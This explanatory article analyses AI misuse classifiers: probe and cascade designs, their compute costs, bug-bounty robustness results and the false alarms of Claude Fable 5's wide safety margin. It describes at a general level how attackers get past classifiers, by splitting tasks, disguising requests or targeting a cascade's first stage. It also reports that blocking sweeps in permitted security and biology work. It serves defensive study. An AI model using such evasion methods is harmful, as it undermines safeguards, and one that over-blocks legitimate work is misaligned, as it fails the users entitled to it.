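The prompt's score is the highest value E reaches. Starting from zero, four tokens in a row that each score 0.9 raise E to 0.84, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 10,000. The third probe adds a question to the end of the prompt about whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the last token. This takes more compute because the large model has to process the question.

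Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. The retrained-layer detectors were worse than separate classifiers with similar scores at labelling prompts like those in the training set, but better at labelling unfamiliar ones, apparently because they build on a larger model. Performance on unfamiliar prompts matters for security because an attacker will look for prompts unlike the ones the classifier has learned from.

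The overheads for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true figures depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps secret. A probe's own arithmetic adds far less than 0.1% overhead, as the example in the first section showed. In a cascade, either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer could screen prompts for a full-size classifier. This would take less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on everything, with no significant loss of accuracy.

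Cunningham and colleagues warned that nobody had attacked these detectors directly, although some test prompts came from people trying to get past other classifiers on other models. Probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is already manipulating. The study also covered only prompts, not answers.

### Why one classifier reads the whole exchange

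The first version used two classifiers, each checking half of a conversation, and attackers learned to split up or disguise harmful material so that neither half looked dangerous alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in context, a batch of tokens at a time.

Disguising a request also hurts the attacker by making the model's answers less accurate. When the researchers applied two such attacks to questions from a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference suggests that a persistent attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

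The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than its predecessor because a Haiku-sized model now checked the answers instead of a smaller one. This increase is surprisingly large if answers make up only 3% of the tokens. One likely reason is that checking an answer repeatedly as it grows takes more compute than reading it once. Sharma and colleagues had assumed a single reading for simplicity, so the original 23.7% overhead may have been somewhat low.

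### A cascade of two language models

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. The main classifier was now a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one cost about a third as much to run. It passed on about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade formula gives

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

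The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units of compute, or 77%. Eliminating escalation entirely would only reduce the total to 0.33, so any larger saving had to come from a first stage that uses less compute.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier it replaced. Most of that improvement came from the new main classifier and the more efficient software around it, which used three times less compute even without the cascade. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts (1 divided by 0.43). The paper doesn't explain the gap.

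### Training a probe on unfinished answers

Using an activation probe as the first stage takes much less compute. Even a probe that reads all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 activations in each, needs about 21,000 times fewer operations per token than a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training such a probe to work while the model is still writing is hard because the training examples have one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to describe how to make a weapon. Ordinary training treats the opening paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

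The probe first computes a raw score at token t from the activations a_t, with learned weights v and a constant b:

z_t = v · a_t + b.

During training, it then averages the last 16 raw scores, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + ... + z_(t−15)) / 16.

The estimated probability of harm is p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−m_t)). The usual penalty for a wrong estimate, ℓ_t, is −ln p_t if the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − p_t) if it is harmless. Instead of counting every token equally, the training loss gives each one a *softmax* weight, which grows exponentially with its score:

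L = Σ q_t × ℓ_t, where q_t = e^(m_t/τ) / Σ e^(m_s/τ).

The second sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

For example, if an exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 4 at three positions, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so almost all of the loss comes from the last position.

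| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe gets almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless, because it detected the harm when it appeared. The penalty for the one confident mistake in a harmless exchange is nearly three times as large as with equal weights. This weighting suits a system in which a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

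In operation, the system uses a moving average instead of the 16-token average, because that requires storing only one number between tokens. Leaving out either the smoothing or the softmax weights during training made the probe easier to get past, and leaving out both was worst. Reading fewer layers also worsened the probe's performance.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The probe did better than the smaller language-model classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The team cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show how the probe handles very long inputs.

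### What a probe costs on a real server

Besides the probe's own operations per token, moving activations to the probe and waiting for its score adds overhead. Alfano, Stein and colleagues measured this overhead at Reflection AI, a developer of open models, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their probe has about 350,000 parameters and is trained to detect misuse for computer hacking. Its loss also uses softmax weights, but they labelled each part of a conversation separately so that the probe learns where the harm begins. The probe also has a small memory that it updates with each token.

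With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the server's output by 4.8% when it shared one of the model's four processors, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe reduced output by only 0.6% when it ran on a fifth processor, but that was 25% more hardware, so output per processor fell by about 20%. Sharing used the hardware more efficiently in this test, unless one extra processor can serve several copies of the model. A probe's real overhead can therefore be a few percent, even when its arithmetic is negligible.

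The extra complexity seems to have made the probe more accurate. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe found 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set, while Kimi K3, a large general-purpose language model that read the text, found 72.7%. The probe also kept improving with up to about a million labelled passages, whereas Anthropic's simpler probe stopped improving after a quarter of its training data. Alfano and colleagues got their labels from a language model that answered a series of questions about each passage. Doing this on live traffic would take too much compute, but they only had to do it once, for training, and the probe then approximated the model's judgements using little compute.

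### Mixing the probe with a language model

In Anthropic's final design, the probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier doesn't overrule the probe. Instead, the system combines their raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose a harmless chemistry question scores 3 with the probe and −5 with the classifier. The combined score is 1.65 − 2.25, or −0.6, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one. With a classifier score of −1, the combined score would be 1.2.

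Averaging helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose two equally good classifiers produce normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on harmless exchanges and 4 on harmful ones. A threshold of 3.09 gives each classifier a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 82%. If the random parts of their scores have a correlation of 0.9, averaging the scores raises recall to only 84% at the same false positive rate, because both classifiers tend to be wrong about the same exchanges. If the correlation is 0.3, recall rises to 97%.

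These numbers are hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern. On jailbreak attempts, the two language-model classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku-based classifier's. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though the probe uses almost no compute. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

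The probe may detect different things because it doesn't depend on a small model's understanding of the text. If the guarded model has decoded a request, its activations may reveal the meaning even if a smaller model can't decode it. Google's Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against ciphers in particular. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are also harder for an attacker to manipulate than its answers. That is plausible, but a low correlation between the two classifiers on old attacks doesn't guarantee a low correlation on new ones, because an attacker can search for inputs that fool both.

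As in any cascade, the attacker can also target the first stage alone. In production the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so a harmful exchange avoids a second check only if the probe scores it as low as the other 94.5%. That is a stricter requirement than staying below the threshold for refusal.

### The bill in production

Anthropic tested the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without letting its decisions affect users. The table compares it with the earlier systems, with the compute used by the old pair of classifiers set to 100. A "finding" is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

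| System | Relative compute | Findings per thousand attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The last step follows from the cascade formula. If the first stage uses almost no compute, the mean is 0.055 × 1, or 0.055 units per exchange, compared with 0.43 for the cascade of two language models. That is a 7.9-fold reduction, which matches the ratio of 27.8 to 3.5. On a fixed set of test exchanges, the researchers had reported a possible 100-fold reduction relative to the Haiku-based classifier alone. In production the reduction was closer to 18-fold (1 divided by 0.055), because they escalated more traffic.

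If the old classifiers used 23.7% as much compute as the guarded model, the new system uses 3.5% of that, or 0.83% of the guarded model's compute. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to a guarded model that uses less compute. For instance, if the second stage takes a quarter as much compute as the guarded model, running it on 5.5% of traffic adds about 1.4%, which is still very low.

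The improvement in refusals depends on the comparison. Anthropic says they fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05% of queries, but the 0.38% came from the small sample in the first paper. The table gives 0.073% for the old type of classifier in production, which makes the drop about a third. The cascade of two language models refused 0.036%, so refusals rose slightly from that level. Most of the remaining refusals are probably still false alarms, because real requests for help with weapons are so rare.

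### How strong is the evidence of robustness?

The rates in the table are imprecise because they come from very few findings. Attackers produced 13 findings in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 against the cascade and 1 in 198,000 against the final system.

If the final system were as easy to break as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 findings on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The data therefore can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. Even if the final system were as easy to break as the original pair, there would be a 12% chance of one finding or none.

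The evidence for reading whole exchanges is better. Together, the three systems that do so had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts. If all four systems were equally robust, the original pair would account for 13 or more of the 21 findings only about 4.5% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of similar ones. The tests also differed, because for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks.

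The most reassuring result is that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, but this evidence is limited too. Attackers had found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions in 695,000 attempts on the original pair. If the final system were just as weak, the 198,000 attempts on it would have produced none about 32% of the time. The test still partly addresses the warning from 2025, because people were now directly attacking a system that included a probe. Only one of them had much success, with an attack that took 30 hours to develop.

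Some attackers are also more capable than bounty hunters. No bounty participant had got fully detailed answers to every question from the cascade of two language models, but a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't mention experts doing the same against the final version. Anthropic has also given government testers access to its systems at various stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

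Automated tools may soon matter more than human effort in attacking classifiers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a comparison between an automated red-teaming system and its bug bounties from April to September. The comparison used the same eight questions on three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

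The announcement doesn't say whether any of these attacks were universal, how much compute they took, or whether the classifiers included the published design. Anthropic could also let its own system attack freely, while an outsider who repeatedly triggers the classifiers risks an investigation. But finding a jailbreak has so far mostly taken hours of skilled work, and those hours become a poor measure of safety if an attacker can replace them with computing time. Defenders benefit from the same tools because they can use each attack they find first to train the next classifier, including the separate ones that guard Anthropic's later Fable models.

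## Claude Fable 5: a wide safety margin and its false alarms

The classifiers that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 refused about 0.05% of queries. Six months later, Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that intervened in up to 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so the real increase is smaller than these figures suggest. Fable 5 was better than earlier public models at biology and at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a missed harmful request could do more damage. Anthropic therefore chose to block many requests that were probably harmless.

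### Moving the threshold

Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests a *safety margin*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), are routine for attackers and professional testers. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging. Anthropic wants to block the first two classes. The safety margin mostly catches low-risk dual uses, along with some benign requests.

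In an invented example of the trade-off, a classifier scores 25 requests from 0 to 10 and blocks any that reach the threshold. The 20 harmless requests score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The five harmful ones score 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The last column assumes attackers find a disguise that lowers each harmful score by 2.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests caught despite the disguise |
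|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 raises recall from 80% to 100% and the false positive rate from 5% to 15%. Lowering it further to 3 raises the false positive rate to 35% and catches nothing more, unless attackers use the disguise. A wide margin is therefore mainly useful against people trying to evade the classifier. Anthropic similarly argues that many jailbreaks get an attacker a little way into the margin without reaching anything dangerous.

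Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful requests than this example. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and all attackers use the disguise, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 blocks about 200,000 more harmless requests per million and catches 200 more harmful ones, or about 1,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A better classifier would separate the scores of harmful and harmless requests more clearly and produce fewer false alarms at the same recall, but developing one takes time.

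### The launch and the 5% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, and the user got a notice.

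The cybersecurity classifiers had high recall against requests that did not try to evade them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that they flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark that asks a model to write exploits, but only after an average of 27 turns. In a public bounty on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, attackers made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and found two jailbreaks for single tasks but no universal one. Experts at AISI, the British government's testing body, got Fable 5 itself to answer single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

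At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that the rest involved no diversion to the weaker model. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief described this as a false positive rate of roughly 5%. But the figure includes correct detections, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. It also counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had 20 requests, and 5% of sessions had one diverted request each, Anthropic would be diverting only 0.25% of requests.

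Fortune (2026) explains that another figure, 0.03% of traffic, refers only to a separate safeguard against helping people develop frontier AI models. At first, this safeguard made Fable's answers less useful without notifying the user. After criticism, Anthropic replaced it within two days with a visible switch to Opus.

An average across all users is also a poor guide to the rate in any one profession. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's figure. If 2% of sessions involved security work and the system diverted 90% of those, plus 1% of all other sessions, the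 average would be only about 2.8%.

Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration and would reduce false positives after launch. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. thezvi defended the choice in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the practical alternative to using Opus for 5% of requests was using it for all of them. That is a good argument for people who seldom ask about security or biology, but the launch changed little for specialists in those fields, because Fable mostly gave them Opus, which they already had.

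### Why diverting a request costs less than refusing it

When the system diverts a harmless request to Opus, the user still gets an answer, often a good one, so diversion justifies a wider safety margin than refusal does. The rule from payment fraud is to block a request if the probability of harm exceeds G / (G + L), where G is the cost of stopping a harmless request and L is the loss from letting a harmful one through. Suppose L is $1,000. If a refusal costs a harmless user $1, the system should refuse requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a diversion costs the user only 10 cents, the system should divert requests with more than about a 0.01% chance.

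This works only if the weaker model gives attackers little they could not get elsewhere. On Anthropic's hacking tests, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8, which was already available.

Some users got refusals. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they set up a fallback. Attackers can also use the visible notice of a switch to learn which wordings to change, but hiding it would mislead honest users about which model they were getting.

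### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

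Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin. Opus 4.8 and some other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

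The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about new ones. Attackers can also retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Harmless users had lost access to the model for almost three weeks, which was worse for them than having some requests wrongly blocked. If a minor jailbreak can lead to a suspension, a developer has a commercial reason to widen the safety margin even when the extra blocking prevents little harm.

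### Scoring jailbreaks by severity

The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common way to judge that. Anthropic then published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and combines scores on four criteria, each of which affects the economics of searching for a jailbreak:

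| Criterion | What raises the score | Effect on the attacker's costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Going further beyond existing tools | Makes a successful search more valuable |
| Breadth | Working on more kinds of attack | Spreads the search cost over more attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | Needing less skill and effort to use | Makes each use cheaper once the method is known |
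| Discoverability | Being public or easy to find | Lowers the search cost itself |

A technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. A public technique gets the maximum score, so a jailbreak can become more severe as soon as somebody posts it online, because others no longer have to find it themselves.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but today every scanner detects it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also score at or near zero for capability gain. The scale ranks search effort only roughly, so it complements measurements such as AISI's hours of expert work without replacing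 them.

### Retraining the filters

At launch, Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed this filter on 7 August. Its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (the list of rules behind its training data) to describe harmless uses in more detail. They also consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology diversions fell by about 85% in tests. Users could now ask Fable about lab results or symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

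About 85 of every 100 biology diversions at launch were unnecessary under Anthropic's revised rules, unless the new classifier misses many harmful requests. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no recall figure, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a less strict boundary.

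Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and cut false positives on cybersecurity by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Part of the change was a new rule that let Fable look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The rule still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's task. The classifier also interfered less with ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws.

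Anthropic kept a wide margin because the new model was better at hacking, and the classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model was about as robust as Fable 5 in a test with an automated attacker. This suggests Anthropic reduced false alarms without making the safeguards much easier to break.

A wide margin does not always stop an attacker who splits a forbidden task into requests that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions its testers split a forbidden task into requests for things like small utilities or explanations of a type of flaw. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Blocking the individual requests would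 mean blocking ordinary programming help for everyone. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own.

The same arrangement continues with Fable 5.2. It scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The small difference is encouraging for scientists, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate, which the page doesn't give.

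### Vetting the user instead of the request

A security tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal may type exactly the same request. Even a perfect classifier can't always determine from the text who is asking or whether they have permission. Anthropic therefore gives approved users access to models with fewer restrictions. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of organisations that defend critical software. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through two verification programmes, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme.

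Vetting users can make up for an imprecise classifier. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a day for help breaking into networks, ten of them from criminals, and its classifier blocks all 1,000, raising 990 false alarms. Now suppose approved testers, who make 900 of the legitimate requests, use a separate service. The same classifier then raises 90 false alarms, and the share of its alarms that are real rises from 1% to 10%.

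Giving approved users a less restricted model means someone has to check the applicants, and legitimate researchers without approval still face the strict filter. A criminal who steals an approved account also gets the less restricted model. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, which can help it detect such misuse afterwards.

### Undisclosed compute

Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed how much compute Fable's classifiers use. For cybersecurity, both system cards describe a probe followed by a language-model classifier, much like the earlier system, which had an overhead of about 1%. That figure may not apply to Fable, because the probe on Fable 5.1 escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. This could be far more than the 5.5% of traffic that the earlier probe passed on, especially for a model that many people use for programming.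 If the second stage uses a quarter as much compute as Fable, escalating 20% of traffic would add 5% to the compute used, or less if the classifier uses a smaller fraction.

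## Google's probes for Gemini: where a cheap monitor fails and when it asks for help

Google also runs activation probes on live traffic to Gemini, its main family of language models. These probes are very small classifiers that read numbers the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues published the research behind them in January 2026. They tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did not examine the model's answers. Such requests are hard to detect because criminals, security professionals and ordinary programmers often ask for similar things.

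Probes that worked on short prompts missed nearly every attack in very long ones, and Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Changing how the probe combines its scores fixed most of this problem. The resulting probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both often missed attacks disguised as stories.

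### Turning many scores into one

A probe scores every token, but the operator needs one decision per prompt. The simplest solution is to take the mean. If x_j stands for the activations at token j, w for the learned weights and n for the number of tokens, the prompt's score is

M = (1/n) × Σ w · x_j.

Suppose a request for help with an attack is 200 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 5. The harmless text around it scores −1 per token, and the threshold is 0. In a 400-token prompt the mean score is 2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt the mean score is −0.9987, only 0.0013 higher than it would be without the request. A lower threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because the mean scores of harmless prompts are likely to differ by more than that.

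An *attention probe* learns which tokens should count most. A small neural network first converts the activations at each token into a shorter list of numbers, y_j. One set of learned weights, v, gives the token's score, s_j = v · y_j. Another set, q, gives its importance, a_j = e^(q · y_j). The prompt's score is the weighted average over all tokens:

A = Σ a_j × s_j / Σ a_j.

Attention slows the dilution but doesn't stop it. If q · y_j is 6 for the attack's tokens and 0 for the others, each attack token gets about 403 times the weight of a harmless one. In the 400-token prompt, the attack has 99.8% of the total weight and the score is almost 5. In the 900,000-token prompt, it has only 8% of the weight and the score falls to −0.5, below the threshold.

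The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes the same weighted average over a short window of ten tokens, moves the window along the prompt, and keeps the highest result:

W_t = Σ a_j × s_j / Σ a_j, with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t,

final score = the largest W_t.

In the example, some windows lie entirely inside the attack and score 5, so the final score is 5 however long the prompt is. (The real attention and window probes use several pairs of q and v, called heads, and combine their results.)

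A still simpler design, MultiMax, takes the highest single token score for each head, so every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold at random, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of setting off the probe, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Averaging over ten tokens makes a single odd score less likely to trigger an alarm.

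All these probes take little compute, even on long inputs. An attention probe doesn't have to reprocess the prompt after each new token, because it stores the current average A and the total weight Z for each head. When a token arrives with importance a and score s, the probe adds a to Z and then adds (a/Z) × (s − A) to A. The window probe stores the last ten tokens' values and the highest result so far. In both cases, compute grows in proportion to prompt length.

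### Results on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, all short compared with Gemini's context limit. They also set the thresholds using short prompts. They made long test prompts by surrounding harmful and harmless requests with code from public software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
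|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The moving-average probe, the design from Anthropic's 2025 study, caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged three quarters of a set of harmless security conversations written to resemble gradual attacks. MultiMax with 20 heads missed no attacks because it flagged almost everything. The selected probe avoided both problems, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

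Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The main obstacle was memory. If Gemini produced 8,192 numbers per token at the layer the probe reads, as Llama-3.3-70B does, and each took two bytes, a single million-token prompt would fill about 16 gigabytes. The team had to build special software to move the data in and out of the processors' memory.

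Google could probably do this for one final probe, since it trains the probe once and then uses it on all traffic. The computation is a bigger problem when comparing designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of examples. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, building on the most successful ones. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and arrived at designs much like MultiMax on its own. Its final design, which also uses the lowest token scores, missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

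Another solution is to give the probe a memory, as Alfano and colleagues did at Reflection AI, so that it can take earlier messages into account without averaging over all of them. Their probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to about a million tokens, while an attention probe trained on the same data flagged 1.62%. Both probes used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of a harder set of harmless sessions.

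The best way to combine scores also depends on what the probe has to detect. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes that look for high-stakes conversations, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes did. On data like the training examples, an attention probe scored 0.996 out of 1 and a mean probe 0.993. On unfamiliar data, every probe's score fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the mean probe scored slightly higher than the attention probe, at 0.774 against 0.755. Averaging suits this task because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. It suits malware detection less well, since the request can be a single sentence in a million tokens of harmless code.

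### How the errors add up

To rank the classifiers, Kramár and colleagues combined nine error rates into one number. Let F be the average false positive rate on ordinary traffic, H the average rate on "hard negatives" (harmless prompts about security that resemble attacks), and M the average share of attacks missed. The weighted error is

E = (50F + 2H + 5M) / 57.

One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks or 25 extra points of false alarms on hard negatives. The table shows the average of the published rates within each of the three groups.

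| Classifier | F | H | M | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 16.9% | 11.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 9.9% | 19.0% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.0% | 9.1% | 16.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5% | 20.1% | 29.3% | 3.71% |

Each language model in the table acts as a classifier by reading the prompt together with an instruction to look for cyberattacks. Flash Lite, the smallest of them, missed 55% of the long attacks, so using a language model doesn't guarantee good results on long inputs either.

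Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of the selected probe outperformed all the language models, but in their results table that variant has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The selected probe did worse than Flash mainly on ordinary traffic, on attacks disguised as stories, and on attacks that develop over several messages. It missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks as Flash. It missed 26% of the gradual attacks, compared with 14% for Flash, perhaps because its training data contained only 41 of them. The probe was better than Flash at recognising well-known jailbreaks, such as adding a string of odd characters to the prompt, and missed 2.4% of them, compared with 8.7% for Flash.

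The ranking depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The team first set it at 1 instead of 5, and on that measure the rolling-window probe has an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The probe benefits because its threshold can be adjusted to suit the weight, while the language models only answer yes or no. The nearest equivalent for a language model is changing its instructions, but none of the eight other versions the team tried reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. However, with its threshold set for a weight of 1, the probe missed 70% of the disguised attacks in one test, up from 42%. Miss rates like this led the team to raise the weight to 5.

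Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. A probe's result depends on its random starting point, and another 100 training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse best probe. In simulations of this selection process, the selected probe and AlphaEvolve's final design each beat the other about half the time. Both beat the older mean and attention probes much more reliably. Some test sets were also small. There were probably only 61 harmless multi-message conversations, since every reported false positive rate on them is a multiple of 1/61, so a single conversation would change the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

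### Deferring only the uncertain cases

Google's probe has two thresholds and sends Flash only the prompts that score between them. Flash's answer then replaces the probe's. In Anthropic's cascade, the probe passes on everything it flags as suspicious.

One way to find good thresholds is to start with Flash classifying every prompt, then sort the prompts by the probe's score. The probe takes over from both ends of the list, where it is most confident. Each step extends whichever end adds less error per call to Flash saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right on prompts that Flash gets wrong. Repeating this until the probe classifies every prompt gives a curve of error against the number of calls to Flash.

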